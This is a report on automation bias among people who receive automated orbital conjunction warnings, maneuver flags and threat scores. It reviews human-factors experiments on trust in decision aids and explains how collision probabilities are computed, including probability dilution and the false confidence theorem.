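# Automation bias and human judgment in automated orbital threat warnings

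## Orbital warnings, the people who receive them, and automation bias

Space domain awareness means detecting, tracking and identifying objects in orbit and working out what they are doing. Software does the initial monitoring because there are far too many objects to watch by eye. *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026) reports more than 14,000 satellites and about 40,000 tracked pieces of debris larger than ten centimeters. When the software finds something that may matter, it issues a warning, and a person usually decides what to do. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Researchers have studied it mainly in cockpits, cars and weapon systems, and far less among people who watch satellites. Those people can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning.

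### One alert, from radar to decision

An imaging satellite might be orbiting 600 kilometers up, with a fragment of an old rocket due to pass close to it in three days. A military radar detects the fragment crossing its beam and records a short series of distances and angles. These are among the hundreds of thousands of measurements that the US Space Force's 18th Space Defense Squadron collects every day, according to Defense Daily. Software fits an orbit to the new and older measurements of the fragment and estimates how far off that orbit could be.

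The US Commerce Department's new warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), then automatically compares satellites with everything else in the catalog about every four hours, looking five days ahead. The software draws an imaginary box around each satellite. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, the box measures 0.4 kilometers vertically and 25 kilometers both along the satellite's track and across it, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026). The box is long because a small error in estimating air drag becomes a large error in the object's position along its path. Above 1,200 kilometers, where there is almost no air, the along-track figure falls to 2 kilometers; below 500 kilometers, it rises to 44. If the fragment's predicted path enters the box, the software writes a conjunction data message, a conjunction being a predicted close approach.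 Entering a box that size shows that the objects will be near each other but gives little indication of whether they will collide.

ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2014) sets the format of the message, which includes fields for the miss distance and the probability of collision (the computed chance that the two objects will touch). The standard also aims to make automation easier, so at the satellite company, another program may well sort the messages before any controller opens one.

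A controller who opens the message can check much of the information about the company's own satellite, because the company knows its size, position and planned engine burns. The controller can also wait four hours for the next message and see whether the risk is rising or falling. For the fragment, the message gives a fitted orbit and its uncertainty, but the radar measurements behind them stay with whoever made them. Unless the controller buys tracking from a second source, the fragment's orbit and uncertainty have to be taken on trust.

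The company must then decide what to do. It can plan a burn and send the new path to TraCSS, which usually checks it against the catalog within minutes (up to 45 minutes longer if a routine screening is running). It can also wait and hope for better tracking, or do nothing. In its collision-avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) divides the process into screening, risk assessment and mitigation, and notes that the military squadrons that do the screening have no orders to do the risk assessment. Satellite owners must do that themselves or hire someone. So the step that needs the most judgment falls to the recipient, who may be a large company with a flight dynamics team or a university with a few students.

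### What each kind of warning claims

A conjunction data message warns that two objects may collide in the next few days. Whether they collide is soon known, but whether the stated probability was right is much harder to learn. If the message gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision, a safe pass was the expected outcome and neither confirms nor refutes that figure. If the operator moves the satellite, the predicted pass never takes place, so the prediction can't be tested at all. The operator faces a narrow, mostly technical choice between a burn, which uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, and no burn, which leaves the risk unchanged.

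A maneuver flag is an automated notice that a satellite appears to have recently changed its orbit deliberately. Fresh tracking can confirm within hours or days that the orbit changed, and a friendly owner can confirm the burn by email. The flag is least reliable about whether the change was deliberate, because a surge in air drag or a bad batch of measurements can resemble a small burn. The sensible response is usually to track the satellite again, with another sensor if one is free, and to rerun the collision screening on the new orbit. LeoLabs, a California company that tracks objects with its own radars, contracted to deliver maneuver detection data to a Space Force data library for use by both the Commerce Department office behind TraCSS and the Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations cell. The Commerce office wants to know whether a collision forecast is out of date, while the Space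 Force cell wants to know whether the satellite that moved is a danger.

A threat score, the number or ranking that software gives an object or event to show how dangerous it may be, goes further because it concerns what a satellite's owner can do and may intend. Demand for such judgments is growing. "Today, space domain awareness is about understanding intent," Brig. Gen. Nick Hague of the Space Force told the ASCEND 2026 conference, as Aerospace America reported. But radar cannot measure intent. Tsyrulneva notes that close-approach work such as servicing and inspection blurs the line between commercial operations and military purpose, and a spacecraft that approaches another to photograph it can fly much the same path as one sent to damage it. A high score may therefore remain unconfirmed for years, or permanently. Responses to a high score range from closer watching, through moving the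 threatened satellite or lodging a diplomatic protest, to military action.

These differences should affect how well people learn to use each warning. Someone who handles conjunction data messages gets at least a little feedback every few days, while someone who reads threat scores could finish a posting without learning whether any score was correct. This is an inference from the nature of the warnings, but it gives a reason to expect trust in threat scores to rest more on reputation and habit than on a track record.

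### Who receives them

Most recipients of collision warnings are companies. More than 70 percent of spacecraft in orbit are non-governmental, according to the Office of Space Commerce's April briefing, *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). Some of these companies have a contractor access and analyze their messages. SpaceX runs its own warning service, which generates a message whenever two trajectories come within its screening volume, according to Starlink's *CDMs*. Among civil agencies, NASA has two teams that assess collision risks. Flight controllers at the Johnson Space Center cover the International Space Station and crewed missions, and the CARA team at the Goddard Space Flight Center covers the agency's other spacecraft.

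The 18th and 19th Space Defense Squadrons keep the US catalog of space objects. The 19th screens for conjunctions, and the 18th handles advanced analysis, breakups and reentries. Both belong to Mission Delta 2, the Space Force organization responsible for space domain awareness. Because they produce warnings as well as receive them, they are closer to the raw tracking data than any outside recipient.

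The Joint Commercial Operations cell works mainly with purchased data. GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, found that the cell spent $76.8 million on commercial data and services between January 2023 and September 2025, for space domain awareness and other missions. The cell planned to use LeoLabs data for threat assessments, according to ISS Tracker's *LeoLabs lands interagency contract to feed TraCSS and track adversarial spacecraft*. Some new software comes through a Space Force laboratory in Colorado Springs, where companies spend three months working on problems the military sets. Space4Peace's *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* describes this work as part of command and control, the systems operators use to assess possible threats in orbit and decide how to respond.

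Intelligence analysts and commanders come later in the warning chain. An analyst can compare a maneuver flag with other evidence, such as the satellite's history or classified reporting. A commander, for instance at US Space Command, which runs US military space operations, is more likely to see the analyst's conclusion than the software's output, and may have no easy way to tell how much of that conclusion came from the software.

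### The handover to TraCSS

The US military began warning all satellite operators after a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, leaving thousands of pieces of debris. It still sends warnings through the website Space-Track. In 2018 the president ordered the Commerce Department, under Space Policy Directive 3, to take over the civil part of the job, which led to TraCSS.

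As of late 2026, the handover is unfinished. The Office of Space Commerce's program page, *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), lists 94 pilot organizations with over 15,635 satellites in December, up from 17 organizations in February, and read-only accounts for 14 national governments. TraCSS probably already covers most working satellites, but it is still formally a pilot. In August, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) attributed this to uncertain funding. The administration had asked for $11 million for the office in fiscal 2027, compared with $52.5 million the year before, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. These figures came up at a House hearing in July, where the office's director told lawmakers that work would continue and that the office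 was considering user fees and a contractor-owned system. An industry source told FedScoop that the service was in effect already operational.

Meanwhile the two services run side by side. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* states that the military will eventually stop sending routine civil warnings but sets no date. An operator can therefore receive a message from each service about the same conjunction. TraCSS runs the military's own orbit software and relies heavily on the military's catalog, so an error in tracking a fragment could easily appear in both messages, and an operator might mistake their agreement for a strong second opinion. Messages from a separate national center would be a better check, but according to the April briefing, uncoordinated centers may send operators conflicting information, which would leave someone to decide which message to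 believe.

TraCSS will also change the warning message. Under the plan in the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Listening Session April 30 Public Release Update* (2025), both operators in a conjunction will get one shared message instead of separate ones calculated from each side. The message will also have new fields relevant to how much operators should rely on the collision probability.

### Relying too much and too little

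In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe people with automation bias as monitoring both the machine and the task less closely, and giving the system more responsibility than it can handle. Many researchers use a separate term, complacency, for the reduced monitoring. The distinction is useful because a complacent controller never looks at the contrary evidence, whereas a controller can also see that evidence and still trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues give an example of the latter from outside space. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 branch managers for theft based on data from a faulty accounting system, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

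Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine. Suppose a shoebox-sized satellite, about 20 centimeters in radius, is predicted to pass close to a piece of debris, and neither object has a size on file. The TraCSS handbook says the software then assumes a radius of 5 meters for the satellite and 1 meter for the debris, and cautions that the result may overstate the risk. The two radii are usually added together, which gives a combined radius of 6 meters when 1.2 meters would be more accurate. This makes the target area, and roughly the computed probability of collision, 25 times too large. A controller who knows the satellite's size but still burns fuel to avoid the debris because the computed probability was high has made a commission error.

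An omission error occurs when a person misses a real problem because an automated system gave no alert. Suppose another company emails a controller to announce a burn that will bring its satellite close to the controller's, but has not yet uploaded the new path. The screening still uses the old path, so the dashboard shows no warning. If the controller reads the email, glances at the dashboard and drops the matter, they have given the lack of an alert more weight than better evidence. Without the email, the same inaction would have been bad luck rather than bias, because the controller would have had no other evidence to consider.

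Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that is right or better than one's own judgment. An analyst who has seen several maneuver flags on a satellite turn out to be poor tracking might dismiss the next one unread, even if the satellite has moved. Kahn and colleagues also include a case in which bias against the automation caused the harm. All of these errors lack calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how accurate the machine is in the case at hand. The right level of trust can differ within a single message. The owner of the shoebox-sized satellite has good reason to believe the predicted time of the pass but doubt the probability.

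Kahn and colleagues trace over-reliance to the user, the system's design and the organization's rules, using evidence from cars, airliners and missile defense. It is reasonable to expect the same causes in a satellite control room, but these cases do not show how strong those causes are there.

### Counting the alarms

An analyst who dismisses a flag may be averse to automation or merely sensible, depending on how often such flags are right. Any alarm has four possible outcomes.

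| | The event is real | The event is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The system alerts** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The base rate is how common an event is, calculated as hits plus misses divided by all cases. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, calculated as hits divided by hits plus false alarms. When an event is rare, the positive predictive value can be low even if the detector is good. Suppose 10 of 10,000 satellite passes are truly dangerous, a base rate of 0.1 percent. The software catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of the harmless passes, or about 100. The positive predictive value is then 9/109, or about 8 percent. An operator who ignored every alert would be right about 92 percent of the alerts but would miss nine dangerous passes.

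Orbital warnings are hard to sort into the table because the "event" can be defined in more than one way. Nearly every conjunction data message is a false alarm if the event is a collision, but most are hits if it is a pass inside the screening box. Unless an operator and a warning center agree on a definition, they can look at the same record and disagree about whether the system works. Threat scores are even harder to classify, because nobody can say which column a maneuver belongs in without knowing the intent behind it.

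### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system can only recommend an action and a person must approve it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Collision avoidance uses both arrangements. At a small company, a controller must send the command for a burn, while SpaceX's Starlink satellites maneuver automatically. Tsyrulneva cites SpaceX's report of nearly 50,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2024, or about 270 a day, which is too many for anyone to deliberate over one by one.

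Putting a person in the loop is a common answer to worries about automation, but Kahn and colleagues conclude that it cannot prevent all accidents or errors. A controller in the loop who approves an unnecessary burn because the software recommended it makes an error of commission. A supervisor on the loop, who can stop a burn that the satellite starts on its own, is more prone to errors of omission, such as failing to stop a bad burn because no alert appeared and there seemed to be no reason to check.

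## What experiments show about following and rejecting machine advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. It simulated a simplified cockpit on a desktop computer, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving circle centered on a symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

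Each student handled 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid was right about 88 of them, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
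| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Ordinary lapses of attention cannot account for that gap. Commission errors, in which students followed a wrong instruction from the aid, were even more common. They occurred 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23 percent followed all six.

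On average, these students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. People can evidently underrate a machine and still follow its advice, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask operators how much they trust their software.

The aid still improved performance overall. By the averages in the table, it raised students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it got right and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have reduced overall accuracy if it had erred on more than about one event in five, although students would probably have trusted such a poor aid less.

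### Three routes to a commission error

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that people make such errors mainly because of how they divide their attention. A person with several tasks pays less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling and more to everything else. On this account, complacency in monitoring and most automation bias in decisions have the same cause.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how a habit of skipping checks could develop. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check rarely has bad consequences, which makes the user more likely to skip the next one. A visible failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

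They distinguish three ways a user can end up with the machine's wrong answer. The user may not check the advice against other information, may check it and notice a contradiction but discount it, or may look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

In one experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, 42 of them received an automated diagnosis, and the other 14 had to find the fault themselves. Readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the computer recorded which ones each student checked. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid produced a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

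Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than usual. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right, which suggested that they were opening the readings without really checking them.

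A second experiment, with 88 students, tested that idea by stopping the simulation right after the decision and asking what each student had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted a wrong diagnosis, six had not checked it fully. Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been far below normal. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence and still followed the aid, and that student could not clearly explain why.

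Eleven errors are too few to estimate the proportions reliably, and in earlier studies by Manzey's group, most people who erred had not checked properly. But the experiments do show that opening the right information is a poor test of whether someone has verified a warning. A log showing that a controller opened a conjunction data message and its uncertainty data would therefore not establish that the controller had verified the warning.

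Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail once, two (4.5 percent) accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20 percent) who had not. The length of the preceding run of correct diagnoses, five or 20, had no detectable effect, which is some evidence against the idea that carelessness grows with each success. The difference between the two groups is more consistent with a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of the variable aid would have seen it go wrong.

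After one early failure, students took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain roughly their initial level of trust. But their checking stayed high throughout: they checked 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among students who had not seen a failure. Training that includes failures is an obvious remedy to try, though a two-hour experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

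### What false alarms and misses do

The aids in these experiments mostly gave advice about a known event. Many orbital warnings work more like alarms, so the user has to interpret silence as well as sound. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. For example, a controller starts planning a burn because a warning has arrived. Reliance means relaxing when the alarm is silent. For example, a controller turns to other work because the dashboard is clear.

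One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. The loss of compliance is called the cry-wolf effect. After many false alarms, people respond late or stop responding, even to true ones. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, classes this as disuse of automation, meaning too little dependence on a useful machine.

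In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested both expectations by comparing four conditions: no automation, perfect automation, automation that missed events but never gave a false alarm, and automation that caught every event but gave many false alarms. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, summarizes the results but swaps the terms compliance and reliance. As this report uses the terms, misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both.

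It is surprising that false alarms make users rely less on a system's silence, because a system that never misses an event can be trusted completely when it is silent. A likely reason is that users do not judge false alarms and misses separately. A false alarm is conspicuous, so it lowers their opinion of the whole system, and they go back to watching the raw data. If so, a warning service that lowers its threshold to avoid missing anything may lose some of the benefit, because its users will distrust it even when it is silent, as well as when it issues an alert.

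Zuniga and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own, in which the cry-wolf effect did not appear. They built four alarm systems that were equally good at telling real events from harmless ones but had different thresholds. The usual measure of that ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A system that detects 85 percent of real events and gives an alarm on 10 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.04 + 1.28, or 2.32. A more cautious system, with 67 percent hits and 3 percent false alarms, has a d′ of 0.44 + 1.88, which is also 2.32. The two systems distinguish real events from harmless ones equally well, although the first gives alarms far more often.

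Sixty students steered a simulated mining drill while an alarm signaled when a cart, visible only in a second window, was ready to send. They checked the cart after about 97 percent of alarms, regardless of the false alarm rate. They also checked it without an alarm about equally often in all four conditions, so the number of times the alarm missed a ready cart did not seem to affect their reliance either.

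Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how little the students lost by checking. The drill earned three minerals a second and a ready cart was worth 100, so a three-second check lost nine minerals. On average, checking would have gained more than that even if only one alarm in ten had been true, and most were. Nobody told the students about the misses, which may be why they did not react to them. The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because people have much more reason to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong and takes an afternoon to check than one that is usually right and takes seconds to check.

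### The West Point experiment

Few researchers have tested automation bias on military personnel. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a survey experiment on 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The pattern of automation bias resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Respondents with more experience of AI were better calibrated.

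In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each respondent had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Respondents completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the picture obscured. They gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. In some rounds, respondents received no advice and their first answer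 stood.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors using only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model-adjusted chance of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

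The first two pairs of percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the respondent could not have made the error in question. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so when it was wrong, people followed it at about double the listed rate of 3.9 or 9.0 percent.

The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice and allows for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Counting only those rounds, which were half the total, explains almost all of the change, since it gives roughly 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public before any adjustment. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap, so the difference between these two samples is probably real.

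The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. The study counts it as algorithm aversion when a person does not switch to the right answer. But the totals are about what the design would produce if they included every easier round with AI advice, even rounds in which the respondent's first answer already matched the advice. If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as showing algorithm aversion.

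A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. If both groups did as well in the test, right advice contradicted cadets in about 60 rounds, and they accepted it in about 29 of those, or half. It contradicted the public in about 380 rounds, and they accepted it in 78, or about a fifth. Cadets would then be much less averse than the public. Practice had no time limit, so the true numbers must differ, but the published percentages cannot support the study's conclusion that the two groups were equally averse, or its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

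The same reasoning strengthens the result on wrong advice. Members of the public were initially wrong more often, so they had fewer correct answers to give up, but they still gave up more of them.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI improved their calibration, but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it. The AI part of that explanation has little support in their own model, where knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made the error after controlling for group. Selection, motivation and familiarity with aircraft could also explain the difference. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, and 45 percent of those invited completed the survey.

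The cadets were also not serving operators, and a 12-minute survey does not reproduce the conditions of a watch floor. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had started using AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge, but how people respond to AI advice may still have changed. The experiment could not test omission errors, since respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. This is a serious limitation when applying the results to satellite operators, who depend on software to alert them when there is something to look at.

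### Time pressure, difficult checks and displayed confidence

Few studies in this literature test working professionals, which makes a recent pathology experiment useful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with estimates from a working AI model. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

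The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7 percent), a professional who had been right alone was wrong with the AI. The AI helped correct a wrong answer in 29 cases. By this measure, the changes did slightly more harm than good, even though estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average. The 7 percent is again a share of all assessments, not just those with wrong advice. Some of the 38 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how much estimates change over two weeks.

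There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The average error in the affected cases was 28 percentage points with time pressure and 19 points without it. Professionals also moved closer to the AI's estimate when they were short of time. On average, they moved 54 percent of the way from their first estimate to the AI's with the countdown, and 48 percent without it.

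That difference is modest, and other experiments conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and a 2022 study in which time pressure reduced it. Hurried people may do whatever is easiest, which could mean accepting the advice when checking it takes longer, or making a quick judgment of their own when reading the advice is extra work. Neither the pathology experiment nor the West Point one settles this, because a countdown on a single image differs from a backlog of cases.

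The difficulty of checking has a clearer effect on how thoroughly people verify advice. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 98 percent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis. The figure fell to 93 percent when they needed three or four readings, and to 91 percent when they also had to operate the controls and watch the result. On those hardest faults, students whose aid would carry out the repair checked less than students who had to make the repair themselves.

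Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an aid that does more also leads to more commission errors. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out. But they also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on aircraft icing, in which wrong advice harmed pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. By contrast, an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more carefully when the system would act unless they vetoed it, possibly because a fixed waiting period gave them time to look. If so, the delay before a satellite's automatic burn could give a supervisor useful time, provided that the supervisor has something to check.

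Displaying a confidence level should help people decide when to trust advice. Spain tested this with students who searched simulated radar images for enemy targets. Each image appeared for one second. An automated aid then reported a possible target and gave its confidence as 25, 50 or 75 percent, and these figures were accurate. Students said there was a target 36, 54 and 75 percent of the time, respectively.

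A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, so a student who could see nothing useful in the image should always have given the likelier answer. Spain instead treated matching the rate of yes answers to the displayed confidence as ideal. At 75 percent confidence, always answering yes would have been right 75 percent of the time, while answering yes only three times in four would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. At 25 percent confidence, the same student should always have answered no. The clearest mistake was therefore at low confidence, where students reported more targets than there were. The warning seems to have made them see targets that were not there, even when it came with a low number.

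The aid's reputation also affected compliance. Half of the students read that the aid came from a leading military research firm, and half that it came from a small technical college and fell short of military standards. The two aids performed identically, but students complied with the "expert" one 58 percent of the time and with the other 52 percent. On poor images, they followed the expert aid more often than its stated confidence warranted, at every confidence level. The aid did not make students better at finding targets. Their d′ was 0.29 with it and 0.31 without it, both close to guessing.

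The West Point cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction. (The study's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact levels.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good calibration. In ordinary life it might be, because testing usually improves a system, but in the experiment correctness was random, so the tested adviser was no more likely to be right. An operator who trusts a threat score because of its maker's name could also be relying on a label unrelated to accuracy.

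### What carries over to orbital warnings

None of these experiments involved satellites, and several of their conditions would be unusual in a control room. Students in Spain's experiment saw a target in half of all images, and those in Skitka's had something to respond to about every 40 seconds. Truly dangerous conjunctions are much rarer, so warnings have a low positive predictive value. This should make the cry-wolf effect more likely than it was in the mining experiment, where most alarms were true. Opening another message takes seconds, so operators may well go on reading them. Buying extra tracking or planning a burn takes money and hours, so a run of false alarms is more likely to discourage operators from taking those steps. Laboratory work on students cannot establish how satellite operators respond to repeated warnings.

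These experiments did not test long shifts. The cockpit and radar-image sessions lasted about an hour, and the longest runs in Manzey's second experiment lasted about two. Skitka's students missed two-fifths of unannounced events within the first hour, even though they were busy. It is reasonable to fear that operators would miss more in the tenth hour of a quiet night. Experience may offer some protection. In the pathology experiment, people with longer careers gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight.

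Feedback is probably the most important difference. The students in Manzey's experiment became more careful after seeing the aid fail, which they could see because the wrong repair left a warning light on. People who handle collision warnings or threat scores seldom get such a clear signal, so they miss the experience that made the students careful. The students in Spain's experiment learned whether they were right after each of 192 decisions in about an hour, but they still gave too much weight to a warning that had a 75% chance of being false.

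## How a collision warning is computed and what its probability means

Operators seldom find out whether a collision probability was right, so they have to judge it by how it was calculated and from what data. The calculation is quick and well established, but people disagree about what the result means and what to do when poor tracking makes the probability small.

### From two orbits to one number

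The software starts with an estimated orbit for each object and projects both orbits forward to the time of closest approach. The distance between the two predicted positions at that moment is the miss distance. Each prediction comes with a covariance, a table that describes how large the position error is likely to be in each direction and how errors in different directions are correlated. Subtracting one position from the other gives the relative position, and adding the two covariances gives its uncertainty. Adding them assumes the two predictions' errors are unrelated. A bad forecast of air density can throw off both predictions, so NASA advises operators to consider correcting for shared errors.

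Objects in low orbit usually pass each other at several kilometers a second, so the encounter is short enough that the software can treat their paths as straight lines and ignore errors in velocity. It then projects the problem onto the encounter plane, which is perpendicular to the relative velocity. The two objects collide if the approaching object crosses this plane at a point within a disc centered on the satellite. The software treats both objects as spheres, so the disc's radius, R, is the sum of their radii.

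Let x and y run along the two axes of the uncertainty ellipse in that plane, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and let (x₀, y₀) be the predicted crossing point. The probability of collision is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that lies over the disc:

P = (1/2πσ₁σ₂) ∬ exp[−(x − x₀)²/2σ₁² − (y − y₀)²/2σ₂²] dx dy, over x² + y² ≤ R²

Foster and Estes developed this method at NASA in 1992 for the Space Shuttle. The Space Force and TraCSS use it today, according to *Conjunction Assessment Performance and Operational Comparisons* (Wolff, Ramos et al.). NASA acknowledges in *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) that the method's assumptions can cause errors in a small fraction of conjunctions.

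When the uncertainty is much larger than the objects, the bell curve is almost flat across the disc, so its height there multiplied by the disc's area, πR², gives nearly the same answer. If the uncertainty is also the same in both directions, the formula becomes:

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the miss distance and σ is the standard deviation in each direction. The first factor is the size of the target relative to the area in which the object might pass. The second measures how compatible the prediction is with a direct hit. As the uncertainty grows, the first factor falls and the second rises.

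### A worked example, and probability dilution

Suppose two satellites are due to pass 500 meters apart and their combined radius is 10 meters, the default when neither satellite's size is on file. The table shows how the collision probability depends on tracking quality.

| σ | R²/2σ² | exp(−d²/2σ²) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5.0×10⁻³ | 3.7×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁸ | No |
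| 200 m | 1.3×10⁻³ | 0.044 | 5.5×10⁻⁵ | No |
| 350 m | 4.1×10⁻⁴ | 0.36 | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| 2,000 m | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 0.97 | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | No |

When the position uncertainty is 100 meters, the probability is low because the tracking is precise enough to show that a collision is very unlikely. At 2,000 meters, the probability is low because the object's path is poorly known. The object could pass almost anywhere within several kilometers, and a 10-meter disc covers very little of that area.

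Analysts call this effect probability dilution. For a given miss distance, the probability peaks when σ equals d/√2, or about 354 meters here. Beyond that point, worse tracking lowers the probability, so a risky pass can look safe. In this example, the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 only when σ is between roughly 240 and 590 meters. At 2,000 meters, even a predicted miss distance of zero would give a probability of only 1 in 80,000, so no predicted miss distance could have crossed the threshold.

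Hejduk, Snow and Newman's *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* compares the situation to two cars in a large parking lot. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, they are certainly not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they are probably not side by side either, but better information could easily show that they are.

### The false confidence theorem

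Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution is a symptom of a deeper problem. They distinguish real randomness in an orbit from ignorance about it. If a satellite on a collision course fires a faulty thruster in a random direction, a stronger push spreads out its possible paths and makes a collision less likely. Recalculating its orbit with worse data also spreads out the predicted paths, but a collision is no less likely because the satellite's actual path has not changed.

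Their theorem applies to almost any method that uses an ordinary probability distribution to express what data show about a fixed but unknown quantity. For any confidence level and any frequency below 100 percent, there is at least one false statement to which the method gives at least that much confidence at least that often. For example, the method will give some false statement at least 99.9 percent confidence at least 99 percent of the time.

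The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution hardly ever puts more than 0.1 percent of its probability there. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but because probabilities must add up to one, it almost always receives at least 99.9 percent.

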